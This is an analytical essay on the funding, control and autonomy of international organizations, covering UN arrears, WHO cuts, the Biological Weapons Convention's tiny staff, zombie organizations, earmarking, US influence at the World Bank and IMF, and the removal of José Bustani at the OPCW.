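The meeting took place. In August the American government notified Congress that it planned to pay $850 million, its largest payment since demanding sweeping reforms in exchange for continued support, according to AP (2026). In September it transferred $827 million, including $725 million for the regular budget. China has since paid its regular dues in full. By October, unpaid dues to the regular budget had fallen to $1.46 billion from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and a single member owed more than 90 percent of them, an Indian diplomat said in The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The United States still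 owed about $4.2 billion, including peacekeeping dues. Guterres has proposed another cut of $40.8 million for 2027.

The UN did not run out of money in July, in mid-August or at the end of August, as forecasts had said it would. Officials who need money have a reason to predict disaster, and a reader could fairly discount the next warning. But the UN got through partly by postponing payments and work, which does harm that is hard to measure even if the organization keeps operating. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in June that the shortage was already undermining peacekeeping, according to allAfrica's *UN General Assembly President Warns of Deep UN Liquidity Crisis* (2026). She too was asking for money, and her statement is weaker evidence than a count of missed patrols or inspections would be.

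### The WHO without its largest funder

The United States, the UN's largest contributor, pays its UN contributions late and has left the World Health Organization. It gave the WHO notice in January 2025, and its membership ended a year later. It had been supplying between 15 and 20 percent of the WHO's money, mostly through voluntary contributions, and it left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025.

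In May 2025 the WHO's members approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion the secretariat had originally proposed. The organization had 9,401 staff in January 2025. That November, it expected the number to fall by 2,371, or about a quarter, by the middle of 2026.

The same meeting approved a 20 percent rise in members' dues, the second step of a gradual increase agreed in 2022, well before the American withdrawal. Dues supply only about 15 percent of the WHO's income, so the rise was worth about 3 percent of the total. The other members would have had to roughly double their dues to replace the American money through dues alone.

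The assembly that approved the smaller budget also adopted a new pandemic agreement, which gives the WHO's secretariat more to do. Each decision was reasonable on its own, because governments wanted to prepare better for pandemics and had less money to share out. Together, they widened the gap between the work the WHO is assigned and the resources it has. Defenders of the weakness view complain about this pattern most.

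### A weapons treaty with a staff of four

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons, and more than 180 states have joined it. Its permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, consists of four people, up from three before the members agreed at the end of 2022 to add a post. The convention costs its members a total of roughly $2 million a year, including the meetings. By comparison, the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly 80 million euros.

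Even these small sums do not always arrive. By 2018, late dues had left the convention so short of cash that its members set up a reserve fund, which relies on voluntary gifts.

More money would not let the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit inspect laboratories, because the convention gives nobody the right to carry out routine inspections. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have created such a right, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The unit's four officials organize meetings, help governments carry out the treaty and collect the yearly declarations that members promise to make about their biological research and facilities, which only about half of them send.

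Four people and a small budget may well be enough for the tasks in the unit's instructions. But the arrangement is extremely weak for the treaty's purpose, which is that nobody should have biological weapons, because a state that cheats has little reason to fear that the unit will find out. The most important shortage here is of authority, which the members chose to limit, and paying on time would not fix it.

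On their own, budgets are therefore a poor measure of weakness. The UN's case is clearer than the convention's because the UN's members approved both the work and the money for it, and then some did not pay.

### How many organizations stop working

If weakness is common, many international organizations should be doing very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, set out to count them. The study covers international economic organizations from 1950 onward and includes only those with a secretariat and staff, so it leaves out the many trade agreements that exist only as treaties. Gray sorts them into three groups:

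- Living organizations hold at least one internal meeting a year and make some progress toward their stated mandate.
- Zombies keep their offices open and operate more or less regularly, but achieve much less than their mandate would lead one to expect.
- Dead organizations still have a secretariat on paper, but they never meet and show no visible activity.

About 52 percent of the organizations were alive, nearly 38 percent were zombies and around 10 percent were dead. Almost half, then, were making little or no progress on the work states had founded them to do.

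For example, five North African states founded the Arab Maghreb Union in 1988, but it went dormant four months later because of an uprising in Algeria. It still held some meetings until 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president. Algeria organized a summit in 2001, but it collapsed when the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away. In 2012, all the members met for the first time in eighteen years. Researchers who rely on the standard lists of international organizations would have counted the union as active throughout.

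Zombie organizations often change their names. Governments in Central Asia, for example, relaunched their economic cooperation five times in about twenty years and achieved little.

Gray's middle category depends on a judgment about what an organization should have achieved, so an organization with a grandiose treaty falls short more easily than one with a modest treaty. This judgment can also miss success outside an organization's original goals. West African states founded ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it achieved little on trade. In 1990 it turned to security, and many observers now consider its peacekeeping arrangements the most effective in Africa. Gray treats organizations that take up a new mission as an exception to the scheme. In a later policy brief, Gray compares an organization's meetings and activities with its past record, which relies less on the ambitions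 in its treaty.

Lack of money can be a result of an organization's failure as well as a cause. Members often stop paying after an organization has failed to meet its goals, and they begin sending fewer and more junior delegates to its meetings. The lack of money then makes recovery much harder, though a grant to a zombie organization might pay only for more meetings. Gray finds that organizations are more likely to stay alive if they can attract talented staff and if those staff have some freedom to make policy. The location of the headquarters matters because good officials are reluctant to move to an unattractive post.

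The zombies lend some support to Vaubel's opposing view, because their secretariats go on employing people after the organizations have stopped being useful. Staff have a reason to keep an organization open, and members who barely notice it will not bother to close it. But an organization that achieves nothing is not moving policy toward its staff's preferences. At worst its staff are shirking, and the members could stop paying them at any time.

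States close international organizations fairly often. They founded 561 between 1815 and 2005, counting only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of these (39 percent) had ceased to exist, after an average of 23 years. Of the 218, 47 ended within ten years and about half within twenty.

The 39 percent figure is consistent with Gray's 10 percent. It covers two centuries and every subject from river navigation to military alliances, and it counts organizations that have disappeared altogether, whereas most of those Gray counts as dead still exist in name. It also leaves out organizations that other international organizations created. These make up most of the organizations operating today, and the rate may not apply to them.

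The 39 percent figure does not measure weakness either. Some organizations lapsed because nobody funded them or wanted their services, but others ended because of war or because their treaties expired. Governments often replaced technical and scientific bodies with new ones that did similar work, which looks more like reorganization than failure. Security organizations ended more often than average and usually had no successor. Organizations with global membership or several broad functions were more likely to survive.

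The closures are stronger evidence against the escape view than for the weakness view. If secretariats could reliably protect themselves from the states that created them, we would not expect two in five to close, or so many to close young. The closures are weaker evidence about the organizations that survive, which may include those whose staff were best at defending themselves.

### Rich organizations, and cuts as punishment

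Some international organizations have plenty of money. The IMF can lend roughly $1 trillion and covers its running costs with interest on its loans and income from its investments. The World Bank's main lending arm borrows on the bond markets, backed by capital that its members have pledged, and lends the money at a slightly higher rate. Neither needs a yearly payment from the US government to cover its staff's salaries.

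These cases limit the weakness view to organizations that depend on dues and gifts. They also suggest that the founders' choice of funding matters more than how generous the members feel later. But even the World Bank has to ask donors for new money every three years for its fund for the poorest countries. The banks also earn income from their services, and organizations that keep peace or inspect laboratories usually do not.

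A harder objection is that members may cut an organization's funding because it has behaved badly. If so, the cut is evidence that the staff acted independently and that members can punish them for it. Heldt and colleagues assume this when they use budget cuts as one sign of slack. President Trump accused the WHO of failing in the coronavirus pandemic, so its loss of American funding was at least partly a punishment.

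The American government has held back about $153.4 million from the UN over specific objections, in what it calls "policy-based withholdings", according to The Jerusalem Post. This includes $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council, which it accuses of bias against Israel, and money for the UN agency that helps Palestinian refugees. But the total is less than 4 percent of the American debt, which the UN put at over $4 billion in May. The United States disputes the UN's figure, and its demand for sweeping reforms may explain much of the rest of the debt. Still, a shortage that affects the payroll of every department hurts staff who have done nothing wrong along with any who have.

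The principal is the membership as a whole, which approved the UN's budget. In June 2026 the members adopted the new crediting method by consensus, in a text stating that only payment "on time, in full and without conditions" can solve the cash problem. The WHO's members likewise went ahead with the planned rise in their dues after the United States had given notice. In both organizations the members as a group wanted the work to continue, and one government withheld the money for it. Whatever the staff may have done, this looks much more like one member using its share of the budget to press for what it wants than like a principal disciplining its agent.

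## The view that powerful states bend them through money and appointments

When a government withholds its dues, the pressure is visible because the UN publishes what each member owes. Powerful states can also exert influence less visibly, by attaching conditions to voluntary gifts, placing their nationals in senior posts, or talking to the executive head before a proposal reaches the board. Scholars who emphasize these methods agree with Vaubel that most members have little control over international staff, but they think one or a few governments have a great deal.

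### Why weaker members put up with it

The political scientist Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), argues that international organizations work by two sets of rules. Formal rules, such as voting shares and written procedures, govern ordinary business. Informal rules let the leading state temporarily take control when it cares intensely about the outcome. Stone's main example is the IMF, where the United States had 17 percent of the votes but "runs the show", according to PONARS Eurasia's account of a discussion of the book.

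In a later essay, *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), Stone separates three kinds of power. Structural power comes from having a good alternative outside the organization, especially one that would hurt the other members. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results, at some cost, outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the executive head.

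A state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states can, because they have nowhere better to go. Stone therefore describes an exchange, rarely made explicit, in which the powerful state gets its way when its stakes are high and the others get more formal control over ordinary business than their size would earn them.

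An example with invented numbers shows why both sides might accept this. Membership in a lending organization is worth 38 points a year to its largest member, which could get 30 by acting alone. Once a year the organization votes on a crisis loan, and this member would lose 20 points if the vote went against it. If it always had to obey the vote, membership would be worth only 18, and it would leave. The other members get 50 points a year if it stays and 25 if it leaves, and they lose 10 for each decision it overrides. They would rather let it override one decision a year and get 40 than have it leave.

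They would also tolerate two overrides, but three would leave them with 20, less than they would have without the large member. Stone argues that organizations therefore need to attach a penalty to overriding the rules, usually bad publicity, so that it does not become routine. The penalty must be light enough that the powerful state does not disengage, but heavy enough that the others still have a reason to stay.

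How much a powerful state risks by interfering depends on the type of body that makes the decision. Judges have to justify their rulings with legal reasoning, and governments look bad if they pressure a court. An executive head with wide discretion can do a favor without explaining it to anyone. Stone thinks the IMF's weak board, strong management and secretive procedures suit the United States for this reason.

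If Stone is right, American influence should appear in some loans and be absent from most. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), Stone used the IMF's records of the policy conditions it attaches to loans and found that the United States reduced those conditions, but only for important countries in enough trouble to call on its help. For ordinary borrowers in ordinary times, IMF staff had broad authority. A study that averaged over all borrowers could easily miss this influence or make it look trivial.

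Informal practices do not always serve the strongest state. In one of the studies Stone's essay introduces, Mareike Kleine argues that European Union governments depart from their voting rules to help any member facing serious political trouble at home.

### How gifts replaced dues

The informal influence Stone describes rises and falls with crises, while earmarked contributions give donors influence every year. Erin Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, traces the rise of earmarking to two of the UN's early aid programs, the Expanded Program on Technical Assistance and the Special Fund. Members financed both through voluntary contributions. The rules forbade earmarking, but donors still gained influence because no state had to give.

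Members began to relax that rule in the 1960s, when states such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for particular purposes. According to Graham, these donors wanted to add to their unearmarked gifts so that the UN could do more, and did not intend to take control of spending away from the governing bodies. Decades later, donors used the same rules to replace unearmarked gifts with earmarked ones and to limit what the UN did. Earmarked money rose steadily from the 1990s and became dominant about forty years after the rules changed. Governments never had to vote on whether individual donors should direct most of the UN's aid work, and Graham doubts that the proposal could have passed.

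Donors now earmark about three-fifths of the UN system's total income. The share is higher for development and humanitarian assistance, at roughly 81 percent in 2023, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*. In 2022 donors earmarked 88 percent of the UN Development Programme's income, 87 percent of UNICEF's and 65 percent of UN Women's, as reported in Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024). Ten rich countries provide about three quarters of all voluntary contributions, according to Global Observatory's *The UN's Hidden Power Architecture* (2026).

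An aid agency's board may be able to work around a little earmarking by donors, but its priorities matter much less once donors earmark most of the money. Suppose an agency has $100 million, and its board wants to spend $50 million in Chad, $30 million in Nepal and $20 million in Jordan. If donors earmark $15 million for Jordan and $5 million for Nepal, the board can still carry out its plan by spending less of the unearmarked money in those two countries. But if donors earmark $60 million for Jordan and $20 million for Nepal, the board has only $20 million left to allocate. Even if it sends all of that to Chad, Chad gets $20 million and Jordan gets $60 million, nearly the reverse of what the board wanted.

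Poor countries value the equal votes they have in many UN bodies, and some critics in rich countries resent those votes. Graham argues that earmarking should make both groups reconsider. Equal votes give poor countries little influence if the bodies they vote in do not allocate the money, and rich countries that earmark most of what they give can hardly complain that they lack influence. In an earlier article, *Money and multilateralism* (2015), Graham called the result "an increasingly bilateral United Nations".

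Earmarking alone is not state capture, though. A donor that pays for vaccinations in Jordan advances the agency's purpose, even if the board would have vaccinated children in Chad first. Graham told Notre Dame's Keough School of Global Affairs that earmarked money generally goes to things that deserve it, but probably in different proportions from those the members would have chosen together.

In 2018 members tried to reverse the trend by adopting a Funding Compact, under which donors would give more flexible money and UN agencies would become more transparent and efficient, but the unearmarked share of voluntary funding has fallen since then. Graham expects that any shift back to unearmarked money would probably reduce the total, because donors like to use the UN as a substitute for their own aid programs and would give less if they could not choose the projects. Agencies may therefore have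 to accept smaller budgets to become more independent of their donors.

### Who gets the senior posts

Governments also try to influence organizations through the people who run them. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General must hire for efficiency, competence and integrity, with due regard for recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. The Security Council chooses the Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval, so each of the five permanent members can veto a candidate. The Secretary-General picks most of the under-secretaries-general who run the departments.

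The General Assembly has said that, as a general rule, nationals of the same state should not succeed each other in senior posts, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. In practice some do, and French nationals have customarily led the peacekeeping department, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). When a British politician took over the UN's humanitarian work in 2010, an unnamed source told the Guardian that Britain could not conceivably go without one of the top five jobs.

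By custom rather than treaty, an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the IMF. The custom matters because the head controls what reaches the board. At the IMF, only the managing director can formally propose a decision, so a government that the managing director listens to can influence a loan before most members have seen it.

The UN's senior posts do not simply go to the strongest states. From 1947 to 2007, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland were the most overrepresented countries, relative to population, among the 80 or so top officials of the UN Secretariat. Sweden had about 0.1 percent of the world's people but 4.3 percent of the posts, while China averaged about 1 percent of the posts. The United States held more than 30 percent in the UN's early years, but its share fell steadily until about 1980.

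Money and diplomatic effort predict these senior posts much better than population does. Across countries, dues account for about 70 percent of the variation in posts, while population accounts for 11 percent. Dues closely follow national income, so countries may get posts because they pay more or just because their economies are large. Within a country over time, the most reliable predictor is the size of its diplomatic network. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts typically rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

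Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47 percent of the posts in 2007, though they had only 12 percent of the world's population. Most of the posts that Americans lost went to citizens of countries that were American allies in 1950. Those countries' votes in the General Assembly have since moved away from the American position, so the United States lost influence even though the West as a group kept its hold on the posts.

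Nationality is a rough guide to whose interests an official serves. Other governments may accept so many Nordic officials because they trust them to be fair, though countries with a record of neutrality did not get more posts than others. A US Senate committee claimed in 1985 that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the Secretariat were intelligence officers and that many more worked with the KGB. The committee was not neutral, but the Soviet government did manage its nationals at the UN much more closely than Sweden did.

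### The removal of José Bustani

Powerful states can also remove an executive head they dislike. In 1997, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons ban. In May 2000, the members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second term that was due to run until May 2005.

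The United States, which paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, began seeking the removal of the organization's head, Bustani, in January 2002. It accused him of mismanaging money, damaging staff morale and threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him. It also objected that he had offered OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq against members' wishes. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that Bustani answered the financial charge by saying the United States had imposed an inadequate budget and the organization was chronically underfunded. Both sides agreed that the OPCW was in trouble, and it was carrying out only 55 percent of the inspections it had planned for that year.

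After trying to get Brazil to withdraw Bustani quietly, the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council in March. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and eighteen abstained, so it fell short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, where a motion needed only two-thirds of those voting for or against. On April 22 the members removed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The motion passed with 87 percent of the votes counted, although fewer than half of the 98 states present had supported it.

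An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened not to pay the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Some observers suspected that other members had voted with the United States to save the budget. After the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would pay what it owed sooner.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organizations, and won in 2003. In *Judgment No. 2232*, the judges found that the members had acted "at the insistent request of the United States" and had given "extremely vague" reasons. The judges accepted that members might remove a head for grave misconduct after a fair hearing before an impartial body, but said that letting members dismiss a head at will would make officials vulnerable to political pressure. The tribunal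 awarded Bustani, who had not asked for his job back, his pay up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros in moral damages.

The judges did not decide whether the threat to withhold money had swayed the vote, because the lack of a fair procedure was enough to make the dismissal unlawful. So the case does not prove that the United States bought the result. If the charges about Iraq and the punitive inspections were true, the members could also reasonably have seen themselves as correcting slippage. Still, the United States started the campaign, lost the first vote and got its way a month later. Bustani's successors could see what had happened to a director-general who fell out with the largest contributor.

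The United States also had to win 48 votes in public for a motion that many of the members present would not support. This fits Stone's expectation that overriding normal procedure has drawbacks for the state that does it.

### What the lending records show

A dramatic dismissal is weak evidence about everyday decisions. Researchers have looked for political influence on such decisions mostly at the World Bank and the IMF, which keep detailed records of their loans. If powerful states influence the two lenders, countries friendly to those states should get better terms than others in similar economic conditions.

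It is hard to find a measure of a borrower's political value that does not also reflect its economy. One candidate is a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The ten elected members serve for two years, and their votes become more valuable to the United States during that time, but winning a seat does not increase a country's need for development projects. In *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) used data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that countries received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans, while they sat on the Council, after allowing for economic and political conditions and for lasting differences between countries.

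Later work by the same three scholars found that temporary Council members received about 30 percent fewer policy conditions from the IMF. At the World Bank, however, a Council seat seems to make no difference to conditions, according to Clark and Dolan's *Pleasing the Principal* (2020), which covers loans for general budget support between 2005 and 2018. Before the Bank approves such a loan, the borrower has to carry out an agreed list of reforms. The typical list had ten or eleven items until 2012, when the Bank's staff decided to aim for seven or eight.

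Clark and Dolan compared each country with itself over time. When a country voted less closely than usual with the United States on important General Assembly resolutions, it had to make more reforms. The usual effect was small. Moving one standard deviation away from the American position went with about 5 percent more required reforms, spread over about 10 percent more policy areas. The most distant voters had about 30 percent more required reforms than the closest, so a friendly country with eight might have had ten or eleven at the other extreme.

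The finding on the number of conditions is somewhat fragile. It disappears when Clark and Dolan drop observations with missing data, which removes over 40 percent of the sample, and also when they adjust separately for each year. The finding on policy areas holds in both cases. Countries that received more American aid did not get fewer conditions, which is surprising if the Bank was rewarding America's friends.

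Clark and Dolan also interviewed people who had worked at the Bank or represented governments there. None remembered the United States asking the Bank to reduce a borrower's conditions. But the interviewees thought staff might hurry a loan for a favored country, and a loan prepared quickly has room for fewer reforms. Staff might do this to please their largest shareholder, whose contributions help finance the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, or because they see the world much as the American government does. The Bank is in Washington, and about a quarter of its staff between 2006 and 2015 were American. Indians, the next largest group, made up 6 percent.

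Companies may benefit as well as governments. Malik and Stone (2018), in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*, found that when large multinational firms were contractors on a project or had invested in the country, the Bank was more likely to release loan money that the project's performance did not justify. It also inflated its evaluations of those projects. The pattern held only for firms headquartered in the United States or Japan. This comes closer to capture than a shorter list of conditions does, because the Bank withholds money to make borrowers keep their promises.

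### How staff can favor a state without being asked

In *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (2026), Malis, Rosendorff and Smith model how such favoritism could arise even if staff have no loyalty to the United States and receive no instructions from it. They assume, much as Vaubel does, that staff care only about getting projects approved. Because preparing a proposal takes work and a rejection damages the staff's reputation, staff propose a project only if it has a good enough chance of passing.

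If staff gain 4 points from an approved project and lose 4 from a rejected one, they will propose any project with at least an even chance of approval. That chance depends on how good the project looks to the general membership and on whether the largest state, called the hegemon in the model, wants it for political reasons.

In March 2026 the United States held 16.05 percent of the votes at the World Bank's main lending arm, where an ordinary loan needs half the votes to pass. Staff proposing a loan need about 40 percent of the other members' votes if the United States supports it and about 60 percent if the United States opposes it. At the Inter-American Development Bank, where the American share is 30 percent, the figures are about 29 percent with American support and 71 percent without it.

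If two equally mediocre road projects are each likely to win half of the other members' votes, staff will propose the one in a country the United States wants to help and shelve the one in a country it would rather not help. A really good road would win 70 percent of the other votes, so staff would propose it in either country. Malis and colleagues call this "shading" the recommendations. As a result, the approved projects that the hegemon supports are worse for development, on average, than those it opposes.

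The boards of these banks seldom hold formal votes, but the incentive remains. The chair judges the "sense of the meeting" partly by how many votes each speaker represents, and staff can make the same estimate before they write the proposal.

In the model, expertise protects an organization from this kind of influence. The more accurate the staff's assessments are, the more the other members rely on them, and the less the staff need the hegemon's votes to get a good project approved. But a hegemon that gets too little out of the organization may leave. Malis and colleagues conclude that staff must be expert enough to keep ordinary members interested but not so expert that the hegemon loses its influence. The model describes an imagined organization, and in its simplest version the hegemon does not care about development at all. Still, it reproduces Clark and Dolan's main puzzle, favoritism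 without any sign of intervention.

The model also affects how to read the votes the United States loses. Between January 1977 and April 1978, the international lenders voted on more than 500 loans. The United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 were approved. From 1992 to 1996, it voted against development bank loans on environmental grounds more than 100 times and almost always lost. These defeats show that it cannot dictate decisions. But if staff drop many of the projects it dislikes before the board sees them, the votes will understate its influence. A fair test would have to include the abandoned proposals, which are much harder to find than the votes.

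### Legitimate influence, shared beliefs and collusion

A defender of the United States could say that most of this is legitimate. The country has subscribed 16.97 percent of the capital of the World Bank's main lending arm, and the other members agreed to a treaty that gives more votes to members that subscribe more capital. According to Stone, they also tolerate its informal influence because they are better off with the United States as a member.

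That is a good defense of weighted voting. It works less well for informal influence, which gives a state more say than its votes provide, often without other members knowing. A weak state's decision to stay also doesn't show that it approves, since it may have no other lender. But the defense does expose a gap in the evidence for capture. Most of the lending studies show that countries friendly to the United States get better treatment, but few show that this harms the organization's purpose. Economists disagree about whether loan conditions do any good, so a borrower that escapes three of them may be no worse off. Research has also generally found that aid through international organizations is less political than aid from single governments.

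The correlations may also arise without favoritism. A new government that likes free markets may start voting with the United States and cut its deficit in the same year, and the Bank would then have fewer reforms to ask for. Comparing a country with itself over time controls for its permanent features but not for a change like this. The Security Council studies are more convincing because a two-year seat is less likely to coincide with a change in economic policy. Their results are also mixed. Temporary Council members get more World Bank projects but not larger loans, and they face fewer conditions at the IMF but not at the Bank.

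Staff who favor America's friends out of conviction rather than fear are following their own preferences, which is closer to what Barnett and Finnemore describe than to capture. Changes of government in Washington could help to distinguish the two motives. If staff are trying to please the United States, their treatment of borrowers should shift when a new administration has different friends. It should shift much less if they share a long-standing American outlook.

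The possibility of collusion complicates the argument about autonomy more than either of these objections does. Malis and colleagues assume that staff give all members the same information once they propose a project, but Stone's research on the IMF suggests otherwise. In his account, the staff keep the American representatives well informed during negotiations with a borrower but deliberately don't tell the other members what terms the staff would accept, because a leak would weaken the staff's bargaining position.

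Such a staff looks out of control to most members, because it withholds information and the board finds it hard to overrule, but Washington finds it responsive. One member can therefore gain control through the staff's autonomy from the members as a group, and a researcher who measures only how free the staff are from the board would mistake this for runaway autonomy. A stronger board that receives the same information as the largest shareholder would limit both the staff's independence and that shareholder's private influence. Giving management more discretion to protect it from politics could increase both, if the largest shareholder is the one management listens to.

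## How often staff act against the wishes of member states

If international organizations routinely escape their members' control, staff should often act against the wishes of the members as a group, and members should struggle to stop them. If the usual trouble is a lack of money or domination by a few states, most apparent defiance should turn out to be something else, such as unfinished work or a quarrel among the members.

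Researchers have found plenty of friction between member states and staff, and some cases of staff acting against members' wishes. They have not found that large and lasting departures from those wishes are common, but their measures are crude and would miss some of the most important cases.

### Control at home and abroad

Hawkins and colleagues studied three kinds of control. Screening means choosing an agent whose views suit the principal, as members do when they elect an executive head. Monitoring means checking the agent's work, for example through audits or by listening to outsiders who complain. Sanctioning means punishing or rewarding the agent, often through its budget or contracts. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that delegation is not inherently harder to design well between states than within them.

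That conclusion is about the tools states have, so we can't infer from it how often staff misbehave. National agencies also depart from what legislatures want. Hawkins and colleagues think, too, that the protesters in Seattle had good reason to worry about opportunistic officials.

They also point out that some conditions, including disagreement among the principals, are more extreme between states than within them. Disagreement matters more when the rules for reversing a decision are demanding. Suppose the staff of a 20-member organization adopt a policy that 14 members dislike. Those 14 can reverse it if the rules require a simple majority or two-thirds. If the rules require three-quarters, they are one vote short, and if the rules require unanimity, any one of the six satisfied members can block a reversal indefinitely. A national parliament can usually change an ordinary law by simple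 majority, so the same tools may work less well in an international organization.

### The World Bank's environmental record

The World Bank is the best-known test case for these tools. Nielson and Tierney examined its reforms and lending from 1980 to 2000. They argue that the Bank can stray from what its members want, and that members can correct this by changing how the Bank selects staff, monitors work, checks projects and writes contracts.

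The Sardar Sarovar dam in India shows how hard it can be to tell whether staff defied member states. The Bank agreed to help finance the dam in 1985. In 1992 an independent review found that the Bank had not followed its own policies, which the members had approved, on resettling people and protecting the environment. That looks like slippage by the staff, but in October a majority of the members' representatives on the board voted to continue the project, over the objections of the directors for the United States, Japan, Germany and several other countries. India gave up the rest of the loan the following March, and later that year the board created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people harmed by Bank projects.

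The political scientist Tamar Gutner replied to Nielson and Tierney's analysis in *World Bank Environmental Reform* (2005). She accepted that their approach was promising. But she questioned whether their model was new and criticized their methods and data, according to their answer, *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005), which was published alongside her reply. In another article that year, Gutner argued that the Bank falls short of its mandate partly because members give it conflicting tasks.

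Slippage is hard to count when members want conflicting things and do not say which matters more. They may want the Bank to lend more for power stations and also to do less damage to rivers. If staff approve a dam, they follow one instruction and neglect the other. A researcher who counts the dam as slippage has to assume that the members cared more about the river, and the Sardar Sarovar vote suggests that a majority of them sometimes did not.

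### Signs of slack in sixteen UN bodies

Heldt and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out how common slack is. They could not observe it directly, so they looked for four things members might do in response:

- hire an outside agent to evaluate the organization
- set up a committee to monitor it
- cut its budget
- reduce its staff

The evidence came from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that evaluates 28 UN entities and had published standardized reports on sixteen of them. Each sign of slack earned an organization one point, or two if the inspectors discussed it at length. Organizations with at least two points were counted as showing slack. Eleven of the sixteen did, including the WHO, UNESCO and the International Labour Organization (ILO). The World Food Programme and the International Civil Aviation Organization scored zero.

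To find what the eleven had in common, Heldt and colleagues then compared four features: whether the secretariat or the members controlled hiring, how much access outside groups had, how much authority the head delegated to departments, and how vague the mandate was. Two combinations of these features were associated with slack. In both, the secretariat controlled hiring. In one, outside groups also had wide access; in the other, departments had a lot of authority and the mandate was vague.

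Several conditions may help staff act against the wishes of member states. Career officials chosen by the secretariat tend to share a professional outlook that may differ from the members'. Outside groups can supply these officials with information and support. A head who has delegated decisions can blame a department when members complain, and a vague mandate makes it hard to prove that anyone has exceeded it.

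Control over hiring stands out for its strong association with slack. The data cover seventeen cases, counting the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after major changes. Slack appeared in ten of the eleven cases where the secretariat had more control over hiring than the members, but in only one of the six where the members had more. The tourism organization fits this pattern, since its score fell from three points to one after its hiring rules shifted toward the members, though other things about it changed too.

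The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was the only body studied whose secretariat controlled hiring but did not act against member states' wishes. Heldt and colleagues suggest that its precise mandate and heavy use of temporary workers helped. In one year the FAO issued 6,477 short-term and non-staff contracts, almost twice the number of its regular staff. People who expect to leave in a few months have little time to absorb the secretariat's views or act on them.

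### When a cut means poverty

Budget and staff cuts can indicate weakness as easily as slack, and Heldt and colleagues used four signs partly to reduce this problem. But budget cuts appear in nine of the eleven cases they count as slack. Without the points for budget and staff cuts, only five of the eleven would still count as slack: the WHO, the ILO, the Universal Postal Union, the World Intellectual Property Organization, and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. The ILO and UNCTAD would do so only because inspectors emphasized a single sign, which doubled its weight.

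UNCTAD's cut was a fall in voluntary contributions from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010, during the global financial crisis, when donors had other reasons to save money. Donors also decide individually how much to contribute, so the fall does not show that the membership as a whole was displeased. The inspectors did find mismanagement at UNCTAD, but they also found members who took little interest in it.

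The UN Office on Drugs and Crime received the highest possible score, though it is an even stranger example of staff escaping control. Donors used earmarked money to influence hiring, even for key posts. The office was formed in 1997 by merging two bodies, but the inspectors considered the merger unfinished, so two commissions still supervised separate budgets. The office had so little capacity that another UN agency hired most of its field workers. Heldt and colleagues attribute the slack largely to the earmarking and the merger. The same facts could also support the argument that the office was weak and its donors had too much influence.

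Jankauskas (2021) observes in *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* that most of the usual oversight mechanisms now exist in all major international organizations. An organization may set up a committee because similar organizations have one, so the presence of evaluators and committees does not prove that members distrust the staff.

These problems suggest that eleven in sixteen is too high, but the method can also undercount. As its authors acknowledge, it detects slack only after members have reacted. If staff are so well protected that members don't bother to react, the organization scores zero, so the method is most likely to miss runaway autonomy. In the eleven positive cases, members were still able to react.

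*Regaining control of errant agents?* (Heldt 2017) compares the European Commission and the WHO. It argues that whether member states can regain control depends on the type of monitoring, how fragmented the organization is, and whether members can make credible threats. Fragmentation is a problem for members who want to stop staff from departing from their wishes, but it is equally a problem for an executive head who wants to carry out members' instructions.

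### Who told UNESCO to admit Palestine?

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, admitted Palestine on October 31, 2011, by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. UNESCO's constitution required two-thirds of the votes cast, and the motion received 88 percent. Heldt and colleagues count the admission as an example of slack and attribute the decision to UNESCO's executive board, but the board, which is also made up of member states, only recommended it.

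The vote was about as clear an instruction as the members could give as a group, and refusing to carry it out would itself have been slippage by the secretariat. The director-general told members afterward that she was worried about the effect on the organization's finances, so the decision wasn't obviously what her staff wanted.

The United States stopped paying because laws Congress had passed some twenty years earlier, in 1990 and 1994, barred it from funding any UN body that admitted Palestine as a full member. Those laws would have applied whatever the secretariat had done, so the loss of American money does not show that the staff misbehaved. This is another case of one large member withholding money from an organization that was doing what most members wanted.

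### The judges nobody could overrule

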